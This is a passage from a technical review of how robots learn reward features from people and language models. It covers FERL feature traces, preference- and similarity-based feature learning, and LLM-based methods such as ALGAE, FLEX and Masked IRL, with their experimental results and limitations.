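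People who answered questions reported much less physical demand than participants in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after an explanation (3.8 versus 31.7 on a standard workload scale). They also reported lower overall workload (17.4 versus 24.2), but that difference was not statistically significant.

Both 2026 methods assume that the feature is already in the candidate set. If the list omits distance from the laptop, ASQ can't measure how much that distance varies, and the robot can't name it in a question. A person who steers around a laptop that moves between demonstrations may also vary the cup's distance from their own body. Without the laptop feature, the method could wrongly flag the cup's distance from the body as neglected and ask for more demonstrations of a preference the person had already shown as well as they could.

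## Features taught by people, from 2020

A person can teach a robot a feature that isn't on its list, even though the robot can't ask about it. Earlier, *Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Instructed Feature Construction* (Singliar and Margineantu, 2012) proposed eliciting features from a domain expert, and Haug and colleagues had a teacher choose from ready-made ones. An expert may be able to write a feature as a formula. Most people who want a robot to keep coffee away from their laptop can't, but they can move the robot's arm and see when the cup is getting further from the laptop.

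Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues built a teaching method called FERL on this ability in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), first circulated in 2020. The original version adds a missing feature when a person corrects the robot. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to rewards whose features all come from the person.

### Feature traces

FERL learns a feature from feature traces that a person provides. A trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature steadily decreases, so that φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i comes before j. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. They do this in several directions and from several heights, because repeating the same trace would add little.

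The person could instead give each state a number, but the robot would need many numbers, and people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences. A trace only requires them to know in which direction the feature decreases. It also doesn't depend on whether they like the feature, so someone who wants the cup near the laptop and someone who wants it far away can give identical traces. The robot learns the sign and size of the feature's weight later.

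### Turning traces into a function

The new feature is a neural network with two hidden layers that maps the raw state to a positive number. FERL converts the network's values for two states into a probability that s has more of the feature than s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

The training data include every pair of states from the same trace. The ordering loss is

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′),

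where s is always the earlier state of the pair. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it has the values the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. Because the model is probabilistic, the person's hand can wobble without making the data contradictory.

The ordering loss never compares states from different traces. Two traces might both start directly above the laptop, yet the network could let the feature fall from 5 to 3 along one and from 2 to 0 along the other. FERL therefore assumes that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest, unless the person indicates otherwise. It pairs each trace's start with every other start, and each end with every other end, and adds the loss

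L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

This loss is smallest when both probabilities are 0.5, meaning the two states have equal values. An equal pair contributes 1.39 to the loss, while a pair whose values differ by 3 contributes 3.10. Training minimises L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ balances the two terms.

A few traces produce a lot of training data. The average trace in the 2022 experiments had 31 states, which make 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. The starts of the ten traces form 45 pairs and the ends form another 45, making 90 equivalence pairs. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing these, Bobu and colleagues repeated each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10. This gives the 90 pairs a total weight of 4,500, close to that of the ordered pairs.

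The 4,650 comparisons are not all independent, however, because the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states in each trace already imply the other 435. The extra pairs are useful mainly because people are imprecise. A small slip can put neighbouring states in the wrong order, but it rarely does so for states far apart in the trace.

The default assumption about starts and ends doesn't suit every feature. For example, a robot might need to avoid passing over either of two objects and, less strongly, to avoid passing between them. A trace that starts between the objects should have a starting value below the maximum. The person can label a start or an end with a percentage of the feature's range, which the algorithm treats as a fraction v. Before comparing starts, the algorithm adds (1 − v) times the range to the labelled start's value. With a range of 1, a start labelled 80 per cent should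 have a value of 0.8, and adding 0.2 makes it match an unlabelled start at 1. For ends, the algorithm subtracts v times the range from the labelled end's value.

Unlabelled traces don't determine how quickly a feature falls between its extremes. Suppose the true feature declines evenly from 1 to 0 as the hand moves away from the laptop. The square of that feature has the same start and end values and the same order along every trace, but its value halfway is 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the robot learned the square and used the same weight, it would apply half the intended penalty at that distance, which could change its choice when avoiding the laptop conflicts with staying low. A person could reduce this ambiguity by ending some traces halfway and labelling them 50 per cent.

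### From a feature to a reward

In the online version of FERL, the robot already has some features and is carrying out a task. It proceeds as follows:

1. The robot plans a path with its current features and weights and starts to follow it.
2. When the person pushes the arm, the robot estimates β, its confidence that its features can explain the push.
3. If β is below a threshold, which was 0.1 in the experiments, the robot pauses and asks for feature traces. It trains a network on them and adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero.
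4. The robot goes back to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new path.

In the last step, the robot learns from the push that it could not interpret when it happened. If the push moved the cup away from the laptop, the usual update can now increase the penalty for being close to it. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which after teaching is the new feature. Bobu and colleagues based this on earlier evidence that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. Changing only one weight also keeps the robot from inferring a false preference about height from a slight downward movement during the push.

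Asking for traces immediately after a push also helps because the person has just corrected something and probably knows which aspect of the task they want to teach.

The offline version starts with an empty list of features. The person teaches the features one at a time and then demonstrates the task a few times, and maximum entropy IRL fits the weights. With three taught features, the demonstrations have to determine only three weights, while a deep network has to learn both the features and how to combine them from the same data.

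### Six features on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the feature learning on a real robot arm with seven joints. An expert (someone familiar with the algorithm) taught it six features.

| Feature | Typical trace | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | From a raised position down to the table | 20 |
| Tilt of the cup | From upside down to upright | 20 |
| Closeness to a laptop, within 30 cm horizontally | From above the laptop outwards | 20 |
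| The same, with the laptop somewhere new in the test | From above the laptop outwards, with the laptop in various places | 40 |
| Closeness to a person, extending further in front than to the sides | From in front of the person outwards | 20 |
| Being above or between two objects | From above an object outwards, or from the line between the objects, with labels | 40 |

They compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 test states, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. They described one exception, the feature for two objects, where the network learned the general shape but missed the details. Height and closeness to a stationary laptop needed only four traces.

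Overall, the errors were far below those of untrained networks (p < 0.0001). With more traces, the errors fell (p < 0.0001) and the results depended less on which traces the network received (p = 0.0072).

If the laptop stays in one place, demonstrations give no evidence that the hand's position relative to the laptop is what matters. For the fourth feature, the expert moved the laptop between traces to provide this evidence. An untrained user would have to know to move it too.

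### Teaching by people new to the method

Another study recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30, all with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. They watched an instruction video, read a manual and practised on one feature. Each then gave ten traces for height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

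The novices' features were much more accurate than those of untrained networks (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from expert-taught features (p = 0.0964), but this is weak evidence that novices taught as well as experts, because a study with only 12 participants could easily miss a real difference, and Bobu and colleagues expected novices to do somewhat worse.

Participants generally found it easy to think of traces and believed that they had taught the robot successfully. There was weaker evidence that they found the procedure intuitive, and several blamed the mouse. People who taught all three features better than average were also more certain of their success before they saw the results (p = 0.001). This is encouraging because the method relies on the teacher's judgement, but the finding comes from a small subgroup.

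Before participants taught each feature, the experimenters explained it and showed them a three-dimensional picture of it. The study therefore tested whether people can teach a feature that someone has defined for them. A user at home would first have to work out which feature was missing.

### One missing feature, then a whole reward

The online test used three tasks on the real arm. In each, the robot started with two features, the cup's tilt and one other, and lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to a person. The true reward had weights of (0, 10, 10) for these features, so it ignored tilt and weighted the other two equally. Including tilt tested whether the robot could learn to ignore an irrelevant feature.

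Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep maximum entropy IRL, which learns a neural reward from demonstrations. They gave its network the known features as well as the raw coordinates, and chose varied demonstrations that covered the missing feature both alone and combined with the known one. Deep maximum entropy IRL also had more data, since demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces averaged 31.

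FERL's reward was closer to the true one than the deep network's at every amount of data, and FERL improved steadily with more traces. The deep network showed no such improvement, and its results depended more on which demonstrations it received (p = 0.0254). The experimenters also planned paths between 100 pairs of start and goal positions under each learned reward. FERL's paths scored significantly better under the true reward (p = 0.0001).

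The offline test used three true rewards. The first depended on height alone, the second added closeness to the laptop, and the third also added closeness to a person, always with equal weights. FERL received up to ten traces for each feature and one demonstration per feature in the reward. The deep network received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Based on the reported average lengths of traces and demonstrations, FERL's largest dataset had about 1,120 states and the deep network's had 1,920.

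The next table compares the accuracy of the learned rewards. The F statistic measures the difference between the methods relative to the variation among runs, so a larger value is stronger evidence that the methods differ.

| Test | Who taught the features | More accurate reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature missing | Expert, real arm | FERL | F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001 |
| One feature missing | Novices, simulator | FERL | F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001 |
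| All features taught | Expert, real arm | FERL | F(1, 535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001 |
| All features taught | Novices, simulator | Neither | No significant difference |

The large F values for the expert rows need some caution. The first comes from about 600 learned rewards, but these reuse random subsets of the same expert traces and demonstrations. It therefore shows that FERL's advantage doesn't depend on a lucky subset, but not how much the advantage would vary between experts. The novice rows are more informative about variation between people because their features came from 12 different people.

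FERL's advantage in the offline test also depended on the complexity of the reward. When only height mattered, the deep network eventually learned a good reward and produced paths as good as FERL's. With all three tasks combined, the two methods' paths did not differ significantly in quality, but they did once Bobu and colleagues excluded the one-feature task. They reported p = 0.0097, although their F(1, 397) of 5.75 corresponds to about 0.017. Because they made this exclusion after seeing the overall result, the difference in path quality is weaker evidence than the comparison of reward accuracy.

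The most important limitation in these results is that the advantage over the deep network disappeared when novices taught every feature. Every part of the reward was then noisy, whereas only one part was noisy when the robot was missing a single feature and had exact versions of the rest. A wrong feature can do as much harm as a missing one, since the demonstrations can only determine how much weight to give it.

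Bobu and colleagues advised against reading too much into this failure because the deep network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, while the novices had to judge distances in three dimensions on a flat screen. Novices might indeed do better with a real arm. But in both novice tests, FERL also relied on an expert for the pushes or demonstrations that set the weights, so no test covered the whole process with an untrained user.

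FERL adds whatever feature it learns, with no check on its quality. Bobu and colleagues suggested estimating β again after teaching, so that the robot could reject a feature that still doesn't explain the person's input. The robot could also show the person the feature, or some behaviour that results from it, and let them decide whether to keep it.

### What a trace adds to a demonstration

Traces have several advantages over demonstrations of the whole task. A demonstration mixes what the person cares about with how they trade those things off. If the cup takes a wide path around the laptop at medium height, the path reflects the person's concern for the laptop, their preference about height, and the balance between them. In a trace, the person deliberately varies one feature and doesn't have to satisfy any other preference.

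Traces also visit states that a good demonstration avoids. Someone who wants to protect the laptop never carries the cup over it, so demonstrations contain no examples from the region where the penalty should be highest. A trace starts in that region and can also pass through states that are far from the laptop but bad for some other reason.

The remaining advantage is that each trace puts its states in order. Under maximum entropy IRL, a demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a path and doesn't show which of its 61 states were better than others.

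These advantages come from the person's knowledge, and simply adding more features doesn't reproduce them. Bobu and colleagues also fitted rewards that were linear in one to ten random nonlinear functions of the raw state. These rewards were consistently less accurate than the deep network's, and FERL outperformed the deep network when experts taught its features.

### Features that are hard to trace

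The person has to know the feature and be able to vary it by moving the robot. Distance from an object is easy to show. Slowing down near objects is harder, because a useful set of traces would have to cover different speeds as well as different places. Comfort may be too abstract to show at all. A hard constraint that forbids every position inside a boundary and allows every position outside it is also awkward, because the feature drops at a single point instead of declining along the trace. The ordering loss still trains the network to separate every earlier state from every later one, including pairs on the same side of the boundary.

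Correlated inputs can also mislead the network. When a person moves the robot's hand away from a laptop, the elbow and wrist move too. The network could order the states of a trace correctly by using the elbow's position, then fail when the arm reaches the same place in a different posture. Deep networks have the same difficulty with demonstrations, and having only a few traces makes it worse.

The full description of the robot's state had 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 21 joint coordinates, 6 object coordinates and 63 numbers for the orientations of the joints. Networks trained on all of them often relied on the wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues kept only the 27 position coordinates and the 9 numbers for the hand's orientation, but using both sets together still caused problems. For the main results, they trained each feature on either the positions or the orientation, whichever was relevant.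 The feature for two objects improved further when the network received only the positions of the hand and the two objects, and it then learned the details it had missed.

The designers therefore helped with the teaching by choosing the relevant kind of input. They also tried to automate that choice. Using half of the traces, they briefly trained one network on positions and another on orientation, then kept the one that better predicted the other half. This method chose correctly in about 85 per cent of experiments, and a wrong choice made the feature worse. Another option is to ask the person whether position or orientation matters. Neither approach would work directly with camera images, where the inputs don't separate neatly into position and orientation.

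### An extra feature learned from choices

People may recognise the behaviour they want without being able to isolate a feature of it, but they can still compare whole trajectories. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) notes that users can find it hard to identify and describe all the relevant features.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, learned a new feature from choices between two ways of driving. Their simulated car had four hand-coded features: staying in its lane, keeping its speed, heading along the road and avoiding another car. They added one neural feature, φ_nn, so that the reward became

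r(s) = w·φ(s) + w_nn φ_nn(s),

where φ holds the hand-coded features. As in Bayesian REX, the model makes the trajectory with the higher total reward the more likely choice. If the hand-coded features give two trajectories the same total but the driver clearly prefers one of them, training changes the neural feature until it favours that one.

Katz and colleagues showed people trajectories that were optimal for two plausible but different sets of reward weights. An earlier way of selecting informative questions had produced unrealistic choices, such as crashing repeatedly or leaving the road and driving backwards. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and validation and 75 more for testing.

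The learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The best trajectories for almost all the drivers were nearly identical with only the hand-coded features. Adding the learned feature made them vary more between drivers, and they remained safe for everyone except the driver whose predictions had not improved.

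The questions in both training and testing came from rewards that used only the hand-coded features. If a driver cared about something else, the two trajectories might differ in it only by accident. Katz and colleagues suggested updating the feature between questions so that later questions could explore what it had learned. As it stands, the test shows that the feature helps predict choices among fairly conventional trajectories, which is easier than finding an unexpected preference.

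The learned feature also didn't correspond to any single missing concept. For one driver, it was high when the car pointed straight along the road, low near the other car and outside the lanes, and highest just to the left of the other car. Much of this repeats the hand-coded features. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, which are largely the quantities those features use, so some of the improvement probably came from combining them more flexibly.

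The network received only the distance between the cars, so it could not distinguish being in front from being behind. A small follow-up added an input based on the cars' relative position and speed. With this input, the network could make the distinction, and it gave higher values to being in front for the same driver. The new input didn't have this effect for every driver.

### Which two are most alike?

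A person's choice between trajectories depends on which features they notice and how much they like each one. Two people may both notice how far a mug is from a laptop but make opposite choices, because one wants to avoid spills and the other wants to keep the rest of the table clear. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried to learn the features without the preferences by asking people which two of three trajectories were most similar. It assumed that two behaviours seem alike when the features that matter are alike, even if the arm moves quite differently.

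SIRL trains a network that maps each whole trajectory ξ to a short list of numbers φ(ξ), so its features describe trajectories instead of single states. The distance between two trajectories is d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖². If the person picks ξ₁ and ξ₂ and leaves out ξ₃, the loss is

max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₁, ξ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₂, ξ₃) + α, 0).

The loss is zero when each of the two chosen trajectories is closer to the other than to the third by at least the margin α. Suppose α is 1, the chosen trajectories are 1 apart, and the third is 2 from one of them and 0.5 from the other. The first term is 0 and the second is 1.5, so training brings the chosen pair together and moves the third trajectory away from the nearer of the two.

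Once the network is trained, SIRL freezes it and learns each person's reward from their choices between pairs of trajectories. People with different preferences can share the same features, so a new user only has to answer the preference questions.

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people whose judgements depended on four known features. Each trajectory had 19 input numbers in a small grid world and 2,037 in a simulated robot arm task. They compared SIRL with features from an autoencoder, preference questions and a randomly initialised network. They gave every method that used human answers the same number of answers, ranging from 100 to 1,000.

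With enough questions, SIRL's features predicted the four true features better than any alternative did, and rewards built on them predicted new choices better. SIRL had no advantage on the arm with only 100 questions, but with 1,000 it was clearly ahead in both environments.

Random features often did better than features learned from preferences. This is compatible with the driving results, because Katz and colleagues kept four good hand-coded features and gave their network only four inputs. A network with 2,037 inputs can pick up many more accidental correlations. Spreading the questions over more people didn't reliably help. When 1,000 preference questions are split among 50 simulated people, each person answers only 20, which leaves little evidence about any one reward.

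The simulated people always gave the answer that the true features implied. To test real people, Bobu and colleagues recruited ten, mostly with technical backgrounds, and asked each of them 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm. Only the arm's distances from the table and the laptop mattered. Each person then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that required the arm to stay high, and answered 100 preference questions about it.

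Features learned from the pooled similarity answers predicted the true features twice as well as random features did (p < 0.0001). Rewards learned on them also predicted people's choices better on average (p = 0.0246). When the experimenters learned one person's reward on features from only the other nine people's similarity answers, SIRL still beat random features (p = 0.0427). This supports sharing features between users, though only among people told to consider the same two features.

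The improvement was much smaller than in the simulations. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the angle from which they viewed the arm. Others struggled when both features changed at once. Suppose one trajectory is high and near the laptop, another is low and near it, and a third is low and far from it. The low, near trajectory shares one feature with each of the others, so to choose its closest match, a participant must decide whether height or distance from the laptop matters more. The answer then depends on the participant's priorities, which the similarity question was meant to leave out.

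Bobu and colleagues suggested building up the features gradually and using the current estimate to choose triples that isolate one feature at a time. They also noticed that participants took longer on some triples than others, so a robot could give less weight to slow answers.

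## Features proposed or written by language models, from 2024

Teaching a robot new reward features takes effort. FERL needed several traces for each feature, and SIRL's ten participants answered a total of 1,000 similarity questions. But much of what people teach this way is common knowledge. A large language model can often infer, for example, that someone carrying coffee past a laptop wants to keep the two apart. Merker and colleagues used language to ask about features the robot already had, whereas the methods in this section use language models to decide which features to include or to write the whole reward.

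A language model's guess matters most when the demonstrations leave the choice of feature open. Suppose the cup's path curves away from both a laptop and a wooden bowl, so that "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the bowl" explain it equally well. If 19 in 20 people who take such a path mean to avoid the laptop, guessing the laptop will be wrong for one person in 20. For that person, further demonstrations would have to favour the bowl by 19 to 1 just to make the two explanations equally likely.

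### Comparing the robot's path with the person's

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, described a method called ALGAE. It starts from a few demonstrations and a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL.
2. Plan the best path under that reward.
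3. Compare the planned path with one of the demonstrations, and stop if they are close enough.
4. Otherwise, give a language model both paths, a description of the task and the scene, and the names of the known features. Ask it for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
5. Ask the model for code that computes this feature from the raw state, add the feature to the list, and return to the first step.

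The coffee robot's only feature is the distance to the goal, so it plans a direct path over the laptop, while the person's path goes around it. The prompt contains both paths, each as 21 rows of 97 numbers, and the positions of the laptop and a person. If the language model proposes the hand's horizontal distance from the laptop as a feature, the next round of IRL can give that feature a weight, and the robot can plan a detour.

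The planned path shows the language model what is wrong with the current reward. Peng and colleagues expected the model to interpret a path more easily than a list of weights. The raw positions also add information, because the totals of the listed features can match those of the demonstrations even when the robot ignores the laptop.

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) gave a vision-language model pictures of a demonstration and had it write a complete set of features as code. After IRL had fitted the weights, the model received the feature totals of the demonstration and of the learned behaviour, and revised its code to address the differences. Chen and colleagues reported 42.3 per cent better task success than earlier methods on simulated robots. However, this feedback can't reveal a missing feature when the demonstration and the learned behaviour have the same total for every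 drafted feature, as in Haug and colleagues' row of five cells.

Chen and colleagues also criticised ALGAE for starting with all but one or two of the true features, and for handling only short tasks, with fewer than five steps. The first criticism is fair, but the second doesn't apply to the robot arm task, where paths have 21 states.

### How well ALGAE found the missing feature

In the main tests, ALGAE lacked one feature. Peng and colleagues then moved either the goal or the relevant object and measured the true reward of the path each method chose, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). On small grids, where the robot had to avoid a stove or lava or visit water, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 throughout. The table gives results for the harder test on the simulated arm, after the relevant object had moved.

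| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model proposes features without comparing paths | Model proposes features and weights | Reward learned from raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

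ALGAE's laptop result is strong, and it held when the goal moved instead, where ALGAE scored 0.90 and the next best method scored 0.63. For distance from a person, ALGAE did no better than having the language model write the features and weights without seeing any demonstrations. The result for height above the table is also less certain than it looks, because the standard errors of the two best scores are 0.12 and 0.15.

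The second column suggests that comparing paths is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because that baseline also proposed all its features at once. Peng and colleagues found that many of those features were irrelevant, so part of ALGAE's advantage might come from adding one feature at a time. The raw-state reward did about as well as a random path, so it is easy to beat. Peng and colleagues did not compare ALGAE with FERL, although they used a similar robot arm, the same number of state variables and some of the same features.

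The prompt also described a fragile cup at risk of slipping, listed the laptop and the person as the only objects, gave the height of the tabletop, and suggested that the robot's orientation might matter, so the four missing features were among a handful of obvious candidates. A test on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, was slightly more cluttered, with a watering can, a plant pot, an apple, a towel and a textbook. A person gave three demonstrations of each task by remote control, such as carrying a wet rag without passing over the textbook. ALGAE's advantage over the model-written reward was larger here than in simulation, because that reward included distances to irrelevant objects.

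The stopping rule is the least realistic part of the simulations. ALGAE compared the two paths using the true features, including the missing one, so it could detect when it had succeeded. Peng and colleagues suggested that a person could make this judgement instead. Without a reliable judge, ALGAE could stop too early or keep adding features, and it has no way to remove a bad one. IRL may give an irrelevant feature a weight near zero, but a few demonstrations may not be enough for this.

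### Corrections in words

A person who can see the problem could simply describe it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method in which the user watches the robot and types a correction. The words change only the feature list, and demonstrations still set the weights. After each correction, a language model makes up to three kinds of edit:

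1. ADD checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes code for it.
2. GENERALIZE works out the purpose of the correction and widens features that serve it, for example from "laptop" to "electronic device".
3. MASK considers each feature in turn and removes it if the task doesn't need it.

The order lets FLEX widen a feature as soon as it has added it, and judge every feature in its final form.

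The coffee task shows why a robot may need all three edits. At first the user sees only a bowl, mistakenly thinks it matters, and tells the robot to go near it, so ADD creates a bowl feature. When a laptop appears, the user asks the robot not to spill on it, and ADD creates a laptop feature. Later the bowl is next to the laptop, so the old bowl feature draws the cup towards the laptop. The user says to ignore the bowl, and MASK removes the bowl feature.

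A phone then appears beside the laptop. Any path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, so the robot behaves correctly even though it has no feature for the phone. The missing feature becomes apparent only when someone takes the laptop away. FLEX can prevent this problem by widening "laptop" to "electronic device" as soon as the user mentions the laptop, before any phone has appeared.

The paper tested the edits on 9-by-9 grids with simulated expert demonstrations, using the same 0-to-1 scale as ALGAE. One alternative started with an exhaustive feature list and only removed features. Another queried the language model once for a new list, without separating the edits.

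| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Remove only | Single query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE can only add features, so its low scores where other edits were needed are unsurprising. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the paper describes its version of ALGAE as using the person's correction but also states that the prompts exactly follow the original, which has no place for a correction. The comparison with the single query is a better test of FLEX's design because the single query could make any edit. Its erratic scores suggest that separating the decisions helps.

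On a simulated arm, FLEX learned the intended reward within one or two corrections and kept its high score over five stages, while the alternatives got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Despite these scores, individual edits were sometimes wrong. In 105 separate trials, the error rate was 8.6 per cent for ADD, 5.7 per cent for GENERALIZE and 3.8 per cent for MASK. If such errors were independent, about 17 per cent of corrections and 61 per cent of five-correction sequences would include at least one. Some errors probably don't affect the robot's path, and later corrections can repair others. The experiments used GPT-4o, released in 2024, so newer models may make fewer mistakes.

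### How far to generalise

Even a perfect language model could not always tell how far to widen a feature. "Don't spill on my laptop" could mean that the speaker cares about all electronics, or only about that laptop because it holds an unfinished thesis. In the simulated arm tasks, the true preference always covered the whole class of objects, so FLEX could not lose reward by widening a feature too far.

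The grid experiments illustrate the ambiguity. In three of the seven scenarios listed for the kitchen, the robot starts with the same two features (goal and fridge) and receives the same correction about not burning itself on the stove. The new stove feature is expected to become a general heat-source feature in two of these scenarios and to remain specific to the stove in the third. The scenes may differ in ways the list omits, but the right answer can't be determined from the words alone.

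*GIFT* uses a person's inferred intent to extend a reward to new objects. It outperformed methods based on visual or verbal similarity in four table-top tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. It has a similar weakness, since its stated limitations include that language models vary unpredictably in how abstract an intent they choose, which changes which objects count as similar. *GIFT* also cannot yet decline to generalise when it is uncertain.

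Both methods also rely on written descriptions of the objects. FLEX's scene file labels the laptop "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". The language model identifies "electronic", not "metal", as the label that matters for spilled coffee. Demonstrations with these two objects could not show this, because both objects have both labels. But if nobody had labelled the phone "electronic", FLEX's code would not find it when searching for electronic objects.

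### From a name to a number

A planner cannot use the phrase "distance from the laptop" until someone turns it into a function, and several functions fit the phrase. For example, consider two paths with three recorded positions each. The first passes directly over the laptop, at horizontal distances of 0.6, 0 and 0.6, and the second stays at 0.38 throughout. If the feature is total distance, the first path scores 1.20 and the second 1.14, so rewarding distance ranks the path over the laptop higher. If the feature instead adds up how far the hand comes inside a margin of 0.4, the first path scores 0.40 and the second 0.06, so penalising the feature ranks the second path higher. Demonstrations can set the weight on either feature, but no positive weight on total distance would rank the second path higher.

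In FLEX, the designers had largely settled this question in the prompt. For the arm tasks, the prompt includes complete functions for the distance to a book, with such a margin of 0.4, and for the orientation of the coffee. It also specifies which entries in the state hold the hand's position. To write the laptop feature, the language model mainly has to replace "book" with "laptop". This is sensible engineering, but it makes FLEX's results weak evidence that a model can work out the right measurement from a name. Peng and colleagues published their prompts for naming features but not for writing the code, so it is harder to judge how much help the language model had in ALGAE.

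A feature's name can also mislead a reader. FLEX's example function is called "distance to book", but its value rises as the hand gets closer to the book. This doesn't affect the planner, because the demonstrations determine the weight's sign. But a person who saw a positive weight on "distance to book" would naturally conclude that the robot avoids books, when it seeks them out.

The example function divides its total by the number of matching objects, so widening a feature without changing its weight can reduce the penalty for endangering any one object. If the laptop is the only electronic device and the hand comes within 0.1 of it, the feature's value is 0.3. Adding a phone at the far end of the table lowers the value to 0.15 for the same movement, and each additional distant device lowers it further.

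Checking that code runs doesn't catch any of these problems. If code fails to run, ELEMENTAL sends it back to the model for repair, up to three times, but a function that measures the wrong thing usually runs without error. A feature trace like those in FERL could test the function. As a person leads the cup away from the laptop, the value of a closeness function should fall, or reach zero at the margin and stay there. Neither ALGAE nor FLEX includes such a test.

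### Telling a neural network what to ignore

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to reduce a neural reward's dependence on irrelevant parts of the state. The language model does not define any features. The learner receives demonstrations, each with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state consists of 19 numbers giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table.

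For each instruction ℓ, the language model produces a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if the j-th number is relevant and 0 if it isn't. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop. Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum entropy loss:

L_mask = E[Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾|ℓ) − r(s|ℓ)|],

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number, and the average is over the demonstrations. If moving the person slightly changes the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, that change adds 0.3 to the penalty. Moving the laptop adds nothing, so the network remains free to use its position.

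Masking makes the problem smaller, but the network still has to learn from demonstrations that the distance between the hand and the laptop matters, rather than their separate positions. Because the network learns this, nobody has to choose a formula for the distance.

The method also handles vague instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same endpoints and suggests what the person was avoiding. ALGAE makes the same comparison, but with the robot's current plan instead of the shortest path.

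Hwang and colleagues simulated people with positive, negative or zero weights on five features: distance from the table, the person, the person's face and the laptop, and the orientation of the mug. Excluding the case where all weights are zero, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. They trained one reward network on 40 of these and adapted it to 30 others. The main baseline, a deep IRL network that received the instructions but no masks, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations as their network to predict equally well which of two new paths a simulated person would prefer.

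Using the masks to set irrelevant numbers to zero was less successful than using them in the penalty. It worked well when the masks were correct but poorly with masks from the language model, because the network could not recover information that a faulty mask had deleted. The penalty only discourages the network from using a number, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can override it.

The masks often contained errors. In the next table, precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that were marked relevant.

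| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified by the model | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones. Removing a relevant number is worse here than keeping an irrelevant one, because it trains the reward to ignore something the person cares about. On average, 76.4 per cent of the clarifications included the right meaning. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. A user without an answer key could not identify that round, so the resulting scores are somewhat optimistic.

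Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, which two experts guided by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. When each learned reward was used to choose the best available path, masks from the language model reduced the loss of true reward by 44.8 per cent relative to the unmasked network, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4 per cent. This is direct evidence that a language model's knowledge can improve deep IRL on human demonstrations. The comparison did not include taught features.

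### Rewards written as programs

A language model can also write the entire reward. In GRACE, Sapora and colleagues had a model write and repeatedly revise a program that takes a state and returns a number. The input is a set of expert trajectories and a set of random ones, and the model doesn't need a description of the task. The search then works like this:

1. The model examines some of the trajectories and writes an initial group of reward programs.
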